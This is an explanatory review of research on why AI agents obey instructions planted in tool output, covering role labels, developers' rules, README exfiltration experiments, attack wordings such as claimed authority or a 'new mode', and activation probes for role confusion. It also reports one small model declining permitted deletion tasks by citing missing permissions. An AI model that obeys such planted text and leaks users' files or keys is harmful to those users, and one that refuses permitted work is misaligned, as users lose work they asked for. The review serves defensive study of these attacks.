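# Why AI agents obey instructions found in tool output and trust the context they are given

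## What an agent reads, and whose instructions count

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and reads what they return until it has finished a task. Companies give agents work like repairing software and sorting email, and nearly all of it involves reading text that strangers wrote. A stranger can plant an instruction in that text, and agents sometimes carry it out. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) cites an attack in which an email invitation allowed the attackers to locate their target, extract data and turn on a boiler. Agents also act on false statements in what they read, including statements that contain no instruction.

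Researchers disagree about why agents obey instructions found in tool output. Some blame the training that makes models helpful, since a model trained to follow instructions may follow them wherever they appear. Others think the model fails to track who wrote which text, or relies too readily on what its tools return. More optimistic researchers think developers can train a model to obey the right source but have not finished doing so. Developers also put filters and permission checks around their models, but the disagreement is mostly about how the model itself tends to respond to a planted instruction without those safeguards.

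### The loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to install a software project she found in a public repository. The application that runs the agent stores her request as a message in a list. An earlier message in the list comes from the developer, the person or company that built the application. It contains standing instructions and describes each available tool. The model receives the whole list and generates the next message.

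Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models' behaviour, a model can address a message to a tool. When it does, the application runs the tool, adds the response to the list of messages, and calls the model again. This repeats until the model generates a message with a flag that ends its turn.

For the installation, the first call would probably open the project's README, the file in which maintainers explain what the software does and how to set it up. The text of the README is added to the list. The model then runs again on the longer list and generates a command from the README's first step, and the output of that command is added too. If a component is missing, an error message appears, and the model's next command tries to fix the problem. *You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that install software, reduces this cycle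 to three stages, which are observe, reason and act.

The model's context is everything in the list at a given moment. Apart from what it learned in training, the model has only this context to go on. To check whether a step is genuine, it can at best make another tool call or end its turn with a question to the user. Some tool calls are hard to undo; OpenAI gives sending an email and deleting a file as examples.

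### One stream of text

The list of messages is a convenience for programmers. The model receives a single sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), with special markers showing where each message begins and which role it has. A role labels the source of a message's text. The table below combines the roles in OpenAI's rules with Ye and colleagues' account of how a model should treat them.

| Role | Where the text comes from | What the model should do with it |
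|---|---|---|
| System | The company that provides the model | Obey it, within the company's fixed rules |
| Developer | Whoever built the application | Obey it unless it conflicts with the above |
| User | The person making the request | Obey it unless it conflicts with the above |
| Model | The model's own earlier output | Trust it and continue from it |
| Tool | Web pages, files, command output, error messages | Take it into account, never obey it |

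The application sets the labels, so someone who writes a web page cannot change the label on its text. The labels are therefore a sound record of where text came from, but they do not enforce anything. When an operating system denies a program access to a file, the wording of the program's request makes no difference. But a model processes the words under a tool label in the same computation as the user's words, and whether it discounts them depends on what it learned in training, including any training on which sources take priority. Ye and colleagues compare the problem to a request to transfer funds, which is routine from a manager and potentially catastrophic from a stranger, even when the wording is identical.

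### Authority and credence

An agent can trust a text in two ways. It gives the text authority if it treats its instructions as ones it should follow, and credence if it acts as though its contents were true. Both terms describe the agent's behaviour, regardless of what happens inside it.

How believable a source is often differs from how much authority it has to give instructions. An agent has good reason to believe a weather forecast, but the forecast has no authority over what the agent does. A user who asks for a repair to the wrong file has full authority over the task but is mistaken about the file. Most tool output is like the forecast. The agent called the tool because the task required some fact, and there would be little point in calling tools if it disbelieved every result.

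An attacker can exploit either an agent's obedience to instructions in tool output or its trust in the context it is given. Even an agent that disregards every command in tool output can be misled by a planted error message stating that a package has moved to a new address. The message contains no command, but an agent trying to help the user may conclude that it should use the new address and download the wrong package.

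Gros and Gleave (2026), in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, had models grade answers to maths problems while automated attackers tried to win a passing grade for an answer that solved nothing. The attackers often arrived at text claiming that the answer had already passed verification. Gros and Gleave suggest that such a claim may be more convincing inside a tool result because tools are often a source of truth in training. This is speculation, and their models were acting as judges rather than as agents with a job to do. But it concerns what models believe, so a rule about whose instructions to follow would not address it.

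### The developers' written rules

OpenAI ranks instructions by their source. Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them. Instructions from the system, the developer and the user come next, followed by guidelines, which are defaults that context can override. Tool messages have no authority, and neither do quoted text, images, file attachments or the model's own earlier messages. An agent therefore isn't obliged to do something just because it said it would. By default, the model must treat any instruction inside a tool result "as information rather than instructions to follow".

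Taken alone, that rule would keep the agent from installing the project, because the steps are in the README and the README is tool output. So the rule also allows an instruction from someone with authority to give authority to a tool's output, explicitly or implicitly. When a user asks a coding agent to implement a feature, OpenAI expects the agent to follow README files, relevant comments in the code, and AGENTS files, in which maintainers leave guidance for agents. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company clarified in October 2025 that models may sometimes treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority, if doing so fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. The notes on two later revisions, in December 2025 and August 2026, list no change to the rule, though both mention unspecified small edits.

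The model must judge how far this delegated authority extends. It should ignore instructions that clearly have nothing to do with the task, and follow those that the user clearly intended and that carry little risk. If the user might have intended an instruction but it could have serious side effects, the model should ask. Otherwise it should make its best guess and state its assumptions prominently. The location of the text also matters. An AGENTS file in the project's own directory deserves more trust than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none. Users seldom spell any of this out, so OpenAI, in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, expects an agent to fill in missing details while keeping real-world side effects under control.

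Even explicit permission to follow instructions from another source has limits. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the model to follow the security instructions on a company wiki. An attacker has tampered with the page, so it now mixes ordinary policy with instructions to disable two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. OpenAI wants the model to point out the odd instructions and check with the user before changing anything.

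Anthropic's rules for its Claude models start from much the same idea. The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 distinguishes Claude's principals, whose instructions count, from everything else in a conversation. The principals are Anthropic, the operators who build on Claude, and users. An instruction in a document, a search result or a tool output is information for Claude to weigh. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should note that they are there and decide what to do based on what its principals want.

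Both companies' formula settles how much authority tool output has by default. It does much less to settle how far an agent should believe that output, which may be false. OpenAI's advice on trustworthy and untrustworthy files helps somewhat, but a file in the right directory can still contain lies.

Other developers have published less. Gros and Gleave report that Meta expects its latest model to follow an order of priority among sources, while many other providers do not appear to publish any such document. A written rule also shows only what a developer wants. OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and on its alignment blog it reports overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, an older model, and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those figures cover the whole document, including personality and tone, so they do not separately measure compliance with the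 rule on tool output.

### Open commands and disguised ones

Prompt injection is an attack in which text from a source with little authority influences the model as if it came from a source with more. In indirect prompt injection, the text reaches the model through a tool, and the attacker never interacts with the agent directly. Kao and colleagues assume that the attacker only has to publish or edit a file the agent might read. The attacker can create a repository, or add a change to a popular project's documentation, where reviewers may overlook it. Because agents follow links, the attacker can also alter a page several links away from the README.

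The crudest planted text is an order for the model to ignore its earlier instructions and do something else. The order is unrelated to the task and doesn't sound like something a maintainer would write. OpenAI uses it in the Model Spec as a standard example of what a model should resist.

A semantic injection reads as ordinary guidance for the task at hand. Kao and colleagues phrase the same act, sending a private file to an outsider, as a bare command to upload the file, as security advice to keep a backup, as a friendly proposal to share it with the team, and as company policy. The harm is the same in every version, but only the bare command is likely to seem odd to a reader.

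The instruction can also be worded more like an offer than an order. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks whether she qualifies for a tax credit, and her agent finds a web page that offers instant verification through a link with slots for her income and social security number. If the agent follows the link, it may expose both.

The default rule is enough to stop an injection that openly tells the model to drop its task, provided the model follows the rule. A semantic injection is harder to stop because it looks like text the user has given authority to, which falls under the second half of the rule. The model has to notice that one step among many goes beyond what the user meant.

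### Two measures

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Utility is the share of the user's legitimate tasks that the agent completes. Neither number means much without the other, because an agent that refused to read any tool output would have an attack success rate of zero but would fail every task that requires reading it.

The attack success rate also depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. If an attack works 5% of the time and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* tries works is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or about 40% for ten tries and over 99% for a hundred. Real tries are not independent, so an attacker who learns from each failure should do better than this, and one who keeps repeating a hopeless text will do worse. Gros and Gleave gave their automated attackers seven rounds of revision, kept the best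 text from each run, and tested it on 60 fresh questions. Their rates therefore describe selected attacks and are not comparable to rates for first attempts.

Definitions of success vary too. Ye and colleagues, in their test of agents, count an attack as successful when the agent uploads a secret file to a remote server. Gros and Gleave, in a task where models score answers from 1 to 10, count an attack as successful when the model gives the planted text a score of 5 or more. They excluded one model's results on that task because it too often replied in a format the scoring program could not read. Such errors can make attacks appear to fail, so a low attack success rate sometimes reflects a model's mistakes rather than resistance to the attack.

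### The installation, with one step added

In the earlier example, a user wants an agent to install a project. The README lists the usual steps: fetch the components, fill in a configuration file and run the tests. It also includes a step, under a heading about backups, that copies a private file from her machine to a server she has never heard of. The agent follows all the steps in order and correctly reports that the installation succeeded.

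The README had no authority of its own. The user's request authorized the agent to follow only the steps that install the software, and sending a private file off the machine is not one of them. An agent that runs this extra step has treated that limited permission as permission to follow everything in the file.

The agent trusts the word "backup" too readily. The word implies that the copy is for the user's benefit and that whoever runs the server will keep it safe, but the agent's only evidence for either is the README itself.

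Each mistake can occur without the other. One agent might correctly limit the README's authority to the installation but believe its note warning that the setup sometimes wipes personal files. It might then decide on its own to protect the file by sending it to the server that the README describes as safe. Another agent might not believe the backup story but run the step anyway, because the user said to install the project and the step is on the list. OpenAI's rule, properly applied, would stop both agents by having them ask the user first, since she might have wanted a backup and the consequences are serious if she did not. If neither asks, both send a private file to a stranger, so their attack success rate is the same and doesn't show which mistake each one made.

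## The view that helpfulness training is the weakness

On one view, helpfulness training is itself the weakness. Developers reward models for being helpful, which mostly means following written instructions, and a model with that habit will sometimes follow the wrong ones. An agent that copies a private file to a stranger's server because a README listed that step has done roughly what its developers trained it to do.

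People who hold this view may be making a strong claim or a weaker one. The strong claim is that helpfulness training creates the tendency to obey planted instructions, so a model without that training would not obey them. The weaker claim is that any agent good at jobs with written instructions will have this tendency, whatever its source. The evidence bears very differently on the two claims.

### From web text to instruction tuning

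In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text, much of it from the web. Nobody rewards the model for obedience at this stage, but the web is full of recipes, tutorials and forum answers, where a request usually comes just before something that satisfies it. A model trained on such text will often continue an instruction by carrying it out.

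Suri and McCrae (2025) saw signs of this habit in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*. They took base models, which have had only pretraining, and trained them only to summarise product reviews, using examples that contained no instructions. The method is meant to produce a model that treats a planted instruction as more text to summarise, because it never learned to follow instructions. It mostly worked. They tried 72 attack texts for each of two goals, such as making the model add a particular word to its summary, and the average success rate was between 10% and 25%, depending on the model. But the models still sometimes obeyed words like "append", "ignore" and "rewrite", which Suri and McCrae attributed to the tutorials and how-to sites in pretraining data. They noticed this tendency in the outputs but did not measure it separately.

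The next stage is instruction tuning, in which developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses. In most examples the instruction should be followed, so this training does little to teach the model to check where an instruction came from. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) offers an early version of the helpfulness view, conjecturing that models tuned to understand instructions become so good at following them that they also follow instructions in the data they process.

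If helpfulness training is the weakness, instruction tuning should make a model easier to hijack. Suri and McCrae's results seem to fit. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, an instruction-tuned model, on the same summaries as the other models, and every attack on it succeeded. They also conclude that models that write better summaries are easier to hijack. But GPT-3.5 Turbo is a different and probably much larger model than the others. GPT-3.5 also wrote the reference summaries, which gave GPT-3.5 Turbo an advantage on the quality score.

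A fairer test compares the same model before and after tuning. *Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026) did this for three pairs of code models. It gave each model 700 unfinished pieces of a web application, each with a comment asking for an insecure feature, and counted how often the finished code had a security weakness of at least medium severity. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, the role of a customer service agent and sent it messages meant to make it abandon that role.

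| Model | Followed the instruction before tuning | After tuning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 87.7% | 85.0% | Munir and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 | 88.4% | 84.7% | Munir and colleagues |
| Granite 4.0 | 92.3% | 84.1% | Munir and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 28% | Wen and colleagues |

(For the first three rows, insecure code stands in for following the instruction.)

Tuning made none of the four models more obedient, and it made Qwen3-4B much less so. This counts against the strong claim, though neither experiment involved an agent reading tool output. Munir and colleagues prompted the model to complete every part of the code marked with a certain kind of comment, so the user had in effect told it to follow the insecure comments. Pretraining also prepares a code model to finish half-written code. Wen and colleagues put their attacks in the user's message, where a model should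 expect instructions. The drop from 65% to 28% may mean that Qwen3-4B learned to stay in its assigned role, which is different from learning to distrust a web page. The drop also reflects everything the developers did after pretraining, including any safety training.

Comparisons between weaker and stronger models give the helpfulness view more support. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) tested models that answer questions about a passage with an instruction embedded in it. One of these instructions diverted the model from its assigned task. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model followed it 26% of the time, the 4-billion model 74%, and the 32-billion model 95%. This is what one would expect if models use the same skill to follow planted instructions as legitimate ones. *Prompt Injection as an Emerging Threat* (2025) concludes instead that safety tuning matters more than size, because GPT-4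 resisted best among a few older models. But GPT-4 was probably both the largest and the most heavily tuned of them, so it is hard to tell which made the difference.

### Preference training and tool tasks

Preference training follows instruction tuning. People, or models used in their place, compare pairs of responses, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. A rater will usually prefer an agent that finished the job to one that stopped to ask about a step that turned out to be fine. If the rater looks only at the final report, a harmful step in the middle doesn't lower the agent's rating. This could well teach an agent to keep going, but the before-and-after comparisons do not separate the effect of preference training from that of the rest of post-training.

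Developers also train agents by reinforcement learning on tool tasks. The agent attempts a task, a program checks the result, and training reinforces whatever the agent did on the successful attempts. Suppose the task is to get a project's tests to pass, the README gives the right version of a library, and an error message identifies a missing package. An agent that acts on both will probably succeed, while one that stops to question each may run out of turns. Training never rewards the agent for being suspicious unless the developers have deliberately tampered with some of the files.

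Developers also could not simply reward the agent for ignoring every instruction it finds. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a training method against prompt injection, gives the example of a tool result that contains a request for a code sent to the user's inbox. An agent that refuses to act on that request cannot finish the task, and *RAISED* counts such blanket distrust as a failure.

Tool training has a more obvious reason than any other training stage to produce agents that obey documentation. This is still an argument about incentives. To test it, researchers would have to give one model the same planted instructions before and after its tool training.

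### The Trusted Executor Dilemma

Kao and colleagues make the fullest case for the weaker claim, under the name "Trusted Executor Dilemma". Their argument has three premises:

1. The user gives the agent a job whose instructions are in documents, so the agent has to follow instructions it finds.
2. The planted instruction is grammatical, plausible and relevant to the job, so it looks like the instructions around it.
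3. The agent is obedient and helpful by design, and it carries out instructions that fit the task without checking what they are for.

The agent will therefore carry out the planted instruction along with the rest. Developers face a dilemma because an agent that trusts documentation less will also be worse at installing software. Kao and colleagues conclude that the problem comes from the whole approach of building agents to follow instructions and isn't a bug in any particular product.

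The first premise is hard to dispute. OpenAI's rules let a README borrow the user's authority for just this reason.

The second point is weaker. A planted step can be worded like the steps around it and still do something no installation requires, and some models can spot this. When Kao and colleagues asked models whether a README was safe, GPT-4o flagged 90% of the files with a planted instruction and none of the clean ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 80% of the files with a planted instruction, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged only 30%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed them all. GPT-4o's rate fell to 30% when the planted text was in a linked file.

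Kao and colleagues take these results as evidence that models cannot reliably tell malicious instructions from legitimate ones. That explanation seems weaker for GPT-4o, which could usually recognise a bad README when asked to judge one, but also readily followed planted instructions when asked to install something. Its problem may be that nothing about installing software prompts it to check whether the README is safe. This would fit the third premise, and it is a less hopeless diagnosis than an inability to tell the difference.

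### The README experiments

Kao and colleagues collected 500 README files from GitHub, 100 each from Java, Python, C, C++ and JavaScript projects. Into the setup or requirements section of each file, they inserted an instruction that would leak a private file if the agent followed it. Their agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and could use a computer's files, command line and network connection. For each experiment, they averaged the results from three random samples of 200 files. They counted an attack as successful only if the private data reached an outside server they controlled. If the agent sent the wrong file or only pretended to upload something, they counted the attack as a failure.

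The attacks succeeded up to 85% of the time in the best configurations. The researchers compared several wordings and used the most effective one in their later experiments. They report that the programming language and the position of the planted text in the file made little difference.

The method of sending the file made a large difference. In one set of trials, the researchers varied the method and moved the planted instruction from the README to a page up to five links away. The table shows how many of the seven trials in each cell succeeded.

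| What the agent was to do with the file | In the README | 1 link away | 2 links | 3 links | 4 links | 5 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy it to a server with a typed command | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Upload it through an application | 6 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Send it by email | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Kao and colleagues conclude that an agent becomes less cautious after a single link and more cautious with deeper nesting. Seven trials per cell is too few to support much of this. Going from the README to the first link adds one successful upload and one successful email, and makes no difference to copying by command. Uploads succeed less often after the second link, but copying by command hardly declines, and an agent may simply not reach the fifth page.

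The difference between email and the other methods is much too large to be noise. In total, copying by command succeeded in 34 of 42 trials and email in 8. Kao and colleagues also saw many more refusals when the request involved email. They suggest that safety training has made the agent careful about messages to other people but not about file transfers that do the same damage. In these trials, though, the private data was in a file called "report", so the agent could not tell from the name what it was sending.

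The researchers also gave 150 of the READMEs to each of four other models (GPT-4o, GPT-oss-20b, a Gemini model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to see whether they behaved similarly. The test was a simulation in which no data could leave, so a model counted as complying if it called any function that would have leaked something. Compliance rates ranged from 46% to 79%. These rates aren't comparable with the 85% because an attempted leak was enough to count.

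Fifteen people at a European university reviewed three READMEs each, and none of them identified a planted instruction as suspicious. But the researchers had asked them to suggest improvements to clarity and completeness, and had not mentioned security. The result shows that people editing a README take the planted text for ordinary documentation. People looking for an attack might have done much better.

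These results establish that agents of that generation often obeyed planted setup steps, but they are weaker evidence of why. Kao and colleagues never compared a model with more helpfulness training to one with less, so the third premise is their untested explanation of the results.

### Orders, suggestions and claims of authority

Kao and colleagues found that a bare command worked best and that a polite suggestion led to more refusals. The agent's logs showed that it tended to treat suggestions as optional and skip them. Appeals to the team or to company policy fell in between. These results are indirect evidence against the view that agents obey because they are eager to help. If that view were right, a friendly suggestion should work about as well as an order, and perhaps better if it mentioned some benefit to the user.

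Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, tested different wordings of planted text on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The agent had 20 office tasks, such as looking up the week's meetings, and the planted text was in the result of the first tool it was expected to call. Rashidi tried each wording once per task.

| Style of the planted request | Successes out of 20 |
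|---|---|
| Plain instruction with no reason given | 5 (25%) |
| Claim that the extra step would make the answer more complete | 11 (55%) |
| Urgent claim of official authority | 12 (60%) |
| Announcement that the agent was now in a different mode, with new duties | 15 (75%) |

Rashidi reports no statistically significant difference between wordings, but he only compared the claim of authority with each of the other wordings. The lowest p-value among those comparisons was 0.054, just above the usual threshold. He did not test the widest gap, which is between the plain instruction and the change of mode. Fisher's exact test, which he used for the other pairs, gives p ≈ 0.004 for that gap, or about 0.02 after a correction for the six possible pairs. So wording probably did matter for this model, although 20 tasks are too few to rank the three more successful styles.

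The appeal to helpfulness worked no better than the claim of authority, which again is not what we would expect if eagerness to help were the weakness. It is more puzzling that the plain instruction worked worst here, when a bare command had worked best in the READMEs. This may be because a README consists largely of bare commands, so one more doesn't stand out. Calendar entries don't normally contain requests to forward anything, so such a request may need a stated reason. This is a guess, since the two experiments used different models and tasks.

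Other results suggest that compliance depends on the surrounding text. Wen and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B complied 25% of the time when the planted text appeared as a knowledge base entry and 73% of the time when it appeared in a support ticket. In *Self-Study Reconsidered*, Llama-3.1-8B followed a one-line instruction 55.8% of the time and a more official-looking paragraph 87.7% of the time.

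An informal test of 30 models, posted on a web forum, compared a suspicious planted request with one that looked routine. Each model had to summarise a financial report that contained a secret key, and each had a tool for sending messages. The suspicious version labelled the key as belonging to a data-theft service and warned against sharing it. The routine version presented sending the key to an outside address as a compliance procedure. The key was sent by 37% of models in the suspicious version and 73% in the routine one. Of the 27 models with results for both versions, ten passed the suspicious version and failed the routine one, while only one did the reverse. The exact percentages may be unreliable, because the test seems to have used a single run per model and its author builds a product that polices agents' tool calls. The direction of the difference is believable, since the suspicious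 version was easy to recognise as a trap.

Rashidi also moved the planted text to later tool results, and the attack's success rate fell from 60% at the first result to 20% at the second and 10% at the third. Most of the drop occurred because many tasks needed only one tool call, so in 13 of the 20 trials at each later position the agent finished before reaching the planted text. When the agent did reach it, it obeyed in 12 of 18 trials at the first position, 4 of 7 at the second and 2 of 7 at the third. Resistance may have grown somewhat, but seven trials at each later position are too few to show it.

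### Helpful models that resist

If helpfulness were the whole explanation, the most helpful models should be the easiest to hijack. When Rashidi ran the same 20 tasks on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, with the authority wording at all five positions, the model never carried out the planted request.

Part of that record comes from Haiku not using its tools. With the planted text in the first tool result, Haiku called no tool in 9 of the 20 trials, so it never saw the attack in those trials. In one, it answered a question about the week's meetings without opening the calendar. It also made no tool calls in any of the four tasks that involved deleting data, and instead declined the deletion, cited missing permissions or told the user how to do it by hand. Haiku resisted in all 11 trials where it used a tool and could have met the planted instruction. This is encouraging, but 11 successes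 are compatible with a true failure rate of over 20%.

The forum test has better examples, because a model could read the whole report and write the summary without revealing the key. Seven models did this in both versions. Three were Anthropic models, including Claude Opus 4.5, while three other Anthropic models leaked the key at least once. It would be odd to attribute Opus 4.5's success to its being less helpful than the models that failed.

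The README experiments support the same conclusion. An agent that will copy a file to a server but won't email it is still trying to help when it reaches the email step, but it has evidently learned some caution that applies to email and not to file transfers.

The view is also weaker as a claim about agents in general because its evidence comes from older models. GPT-4o-mini came out in mid-2024 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in early 2025. Developers have since trained models specifically to resist planted instructions, and newer models follow them at different rates.

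### The best reply

Defenders of the view can answer the objection about polite suggestions by saying that helpfulness training rewards a model for completing tasks, not for pleasing whoever is speaking. An agent can skip an optional step and still install the software, but if it skips a required one the installation may fail. An agent trained to complete tasks should therefore obey commands more reliably than suggestions, and this pattern appears in the logs from Kao and colleagues' study.

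They can give a similar answer about base models. Pretraining may supply the tendency to carry out imperatives, but a base model is a poor agent and would struggle to finish a long installation. Later training makes the tendency dangerous by giving the model the skill and persistence to act on it. The developers of models that resist may have added training that counteracts the tendency, and a model like Haiku may also resist partly because it attempts less.

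This reply successfully defends the weaker claim but makes it less informative. "Helpfulness" now means being good at tasks with written instructions, which every useful agent must be. If that were enough to make an agent obey a planted step, Opus 4.5 should have sent the key, and it did not. Competence at following instructions explains why a planted instruction can work at all, but not why one competent model obeys it and another does not.

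The models' stated reasons in the forum test offer a hint, though a model's account of its own behaviour may be inaccurate. GPT-5 sent the key and explained that the compliance review required it, as though the invented procedure were real company policy. Opus 4.5 objected that text inside the document was telling it to forward a credential to an outside address. It had kept track of where the instruction came from. Researchers can also look for this tracking directly by examining how a model internally represents the source of each piece of text.

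## The view that the agent mistakes who is speaking

Ye and colleagues argue that prompt injection generally works because the model mistakes who is speaking, an error they call role confusion. In their account, a model infers the source of a text mainly from how the text sounds and gives much less weight to its role label. A planted instruction that sounds like a user therefore gets the user's authority, even though it arrived under a tool label. For example, if an agent follows an instruction on a web page to upload a file, its only mistake may be about who is speaking, since it would have been right to obey the same sentence from the user.

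This explanation depends little on the agent's helpfulness. A very helpful agent could still ignore the instructions in the web page if it kept track of who wrote what. If this view is right, the agent's obedience should also change when researchers keep a planted command the same and change only the cues about who is speaking.

### Why a model might neglect the labels

This mistake is odd because the special markers around each message make it easy to tell who is speaking, and nobody can produce a genuine marker by typing inside a message. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that a model could identify the source of any text by looking back to the last marker and reading the word after it, which names the role. A network with only two layers can do this.

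Ordinary training doesn't force a model to use labels to identify who is speaking. In the training data, text with a user label nearly always looks like something a user would write, and tool results tend to look like web pages or structured data. A model that guesses the speaker from how the text looks will almost always be right, so training rarely corrects it. It guesses wrong when the text's appearance and label disagree, which an attacker can arrange.

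The early evidence that models handle roles poorly came from their outputs, before anyone looked inside the models. Ye and colleagues cite *Control Illusion* (Geng and colleagues, 2025), among other studies, for the finding that moving an instruction from one role to another often leaves a model's output unchanged. They also cite *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang and colleagues, 2025), which showed that a model trained to keep roles apart can instead learn a shortcut, such as relying on where a text appears. Outputs alone could not explain the failure, because a model that behaves the same after the swap may have missed the new role, or detected it and given it no weight.

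### How a role probe works

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it produces a list of numbers for every token. These numbers, called activations, hold whatever the model has worked out about the token so far. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of a token from weighted sums of its activations. Ye and colleagues built probes that predict roles, in four steps:

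1. They took 250 passages of neutral web text for each model.
2. They put a copy of each passage under each of five labels: system, user, the model's private reasoning, the model's reply, and tool.
3. They ran the model on all 1,250 copies and recorded the activations for every token in the passages, leaving out the labels themselves.
4. They trained the probe to predict, from one token's activations, which label the token was under.

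For a token with activations *h*, the probe gives each role *r* a score, *w*ᵣ·*h* + *b*ᵣ, where training sets the weights *w*ᵣ and the constant *b*ᵣ. It then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

P(*r* | *h*) = exp(*w*ᵣ·*h* + *b*ᵣ) / Σₛ exp(*w*ₛ·*h* + *b*ₛ)

A token's "Userness" is the probability for the user role, which Ye and colleagues interpret as the probability that the model takes the token to be user text.

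In the controlled data, a line advertising a barbecue class appears under all five labels, so the probe cannot use the words to tell the copies apart and can only learn how the label changes the activations. Training on real conversations would not have worked, because user text there has both a user label and a user's style, and the probe could have scored well just by detecting questions and requests. If the probe trained on controlled data later gives high Userness to text that has no user label, something about the text must be shifting the activations in the same direction as a user label would.

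The researchers first tried this on a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters and public weights. The user's words averaged 74% Userness with the correct labels and 75% with every label removed.

Like style, position can mislead the same model, which seems to identify system text largely by where it appears. When a correctly labelled system message came 100 tokens into the context, its tokens scored about 5% on average for the system role, while unlabelled text at the start scored close to 100%. This may be why swapping the system and user roles so often has no effect.

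### User messages under a tool label

To test more models, Ye and colleagues took real user messages from 200 conversations in two public collections. They measured the messages' Userness under the correct user label and again under a tool label. If the label alone determined Userness, the measure should have fallen to about zero under the tool label.

| Model | Userness under a user label | Userness under a tool label | Probability of the tool role under a tool label |
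|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tool label lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 percentage points. This pattern held from the early layers to the late ones.

These were genuine user messages, so a planted instruction will usually score lower. In a separate set of 100 attacks through web pages, the planted commands averaged 51% Userness and 33% for the tool role, so on average the models' activations placed them somewhere between the two roles.

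### The same command in 212 settings

Ye and colleagues then tested whether Userness predicts obedience. They wrote one command telling an agent to send out a secret file, and 212 templates to put around it. Some templates stated who was speaking. Others copied the message formats of other AI models or varied them slightly, and 30 controls added only irrelevant text. The agent ran on gpt-oss-20b, and its task was to summarise a Wikipedia page. In each of 1,000 trials, they picked a template and one of ten pages at random, and measured Userness only on the words of the command.

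The agent had one attempt per trial. It sent the file in 2% of trials in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest, with a nearly steady rise in between. Just claiming that the user was speaking raised Userness. Templates that did so made up 24% of the total but filled the entire top 5%. In a companion test, the planted text imitated the model's own reasoning, and success rose from 9% to 90% as the probe more strongly classed the text as reasoning.

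Userness still predicted success in a regression that included the role each template declared, a control for the possibility that templates naming the user are better attacks for some unrelated reason. The coefficient was 6.01, so among templates declaring the same role, raising Userness by ten percentage points multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8.

However, the evidence for this relation comes from only one model, gpt-oss-20b, which is unusual. In their longer account, Ye and colleagues note that its activations separate all the roles especially cleanly. It is also easier to hijack than the other five models. In an earlier test with 100 web pages, an ordinary planted command succeeded 26% of the time against gpt-oss-20b and 0–2% against the others.

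One of those five models, gpt-oss-120b, does not fit the theory well. User messages under a tool label scored almost as high on Userness in gpt-oss-120b as in gpt-oss-20b, yet the larger model hardly ever obeyed a planted command. It may have represented the planted commands as less user-like than real user messages. If not, something other than a correct reading of roles must have stopped it from obeying them.

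### Perceiving a role or memorising an attack

Ye and colleagues offer a possible explanation, using a distinction from Wang and colleagues between two ways a model can resist a planted instruction. With role perception, the model identifies the text as tool output and therefore gives it no authority, whatever its content. With attack memorisation, the model refuses because the text matches a kind of attack it met in training, such as a request for a file of passwords.

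A model that perceives roles should resist attacks nobody has tried before and still upload the file when its real user asks. A model that has memorised attacks should resist familiar ones but fail when the attacker finds a new wording, and it should sometimes refuse a legitimate request that resembles an attack.

The agent in the README experiments was wary of email but not of file transfers, which suggests memorisation. Claude Opus 4.5's behaviour looks more like perception, if its stated reason for keeping the key secret was the real one.

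Ye and colleagues conclude that current models rely on memorisation. They point out that models with nearly perfect scores on fixed sets of attacks have failed close to 100% of the time against human attackers who keep revising their attempts. Imperfect role perception could also explain this result, because a persistent attacker would find those mistakes too. A model might also resist an attack without memorising it or reliably identifying who wrote it, by detecting that uploading passwords has nothing to do with summarising a page.

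By June 2026, Ye and colleagues thought that the leading closed models could mostly resist imitated reasoning. It seemed to them that these models do so by distrusting reasoning that doesn't sound like their own. They see this distrust as a drawback of memorisation, because a model that doubts its own reasoning may not act on it, and people who read the reasoning then learn less about what the model will do.

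Gupta and Tembey (2026), two researchers at the company Operant AI, present some evidence in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* that recognising an attack differs from misreading its source. They ran 2,000 attacks on each of two open models and compared the models' activations with those for 1,000 harmless texts. Their methods included a role probe and PIShield, a detector trained to tell texts with planted instructions from clean ones. The scores below give the chance that a random attack ranks above a random harmless text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

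| Method | Model | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role probe | Qwen3.6-35B | 0.822 | 0.631 |
| Role probe | Gemma-4-26B | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| PIShield | Qwen3.6-35B | 0.637 | 0.898 |
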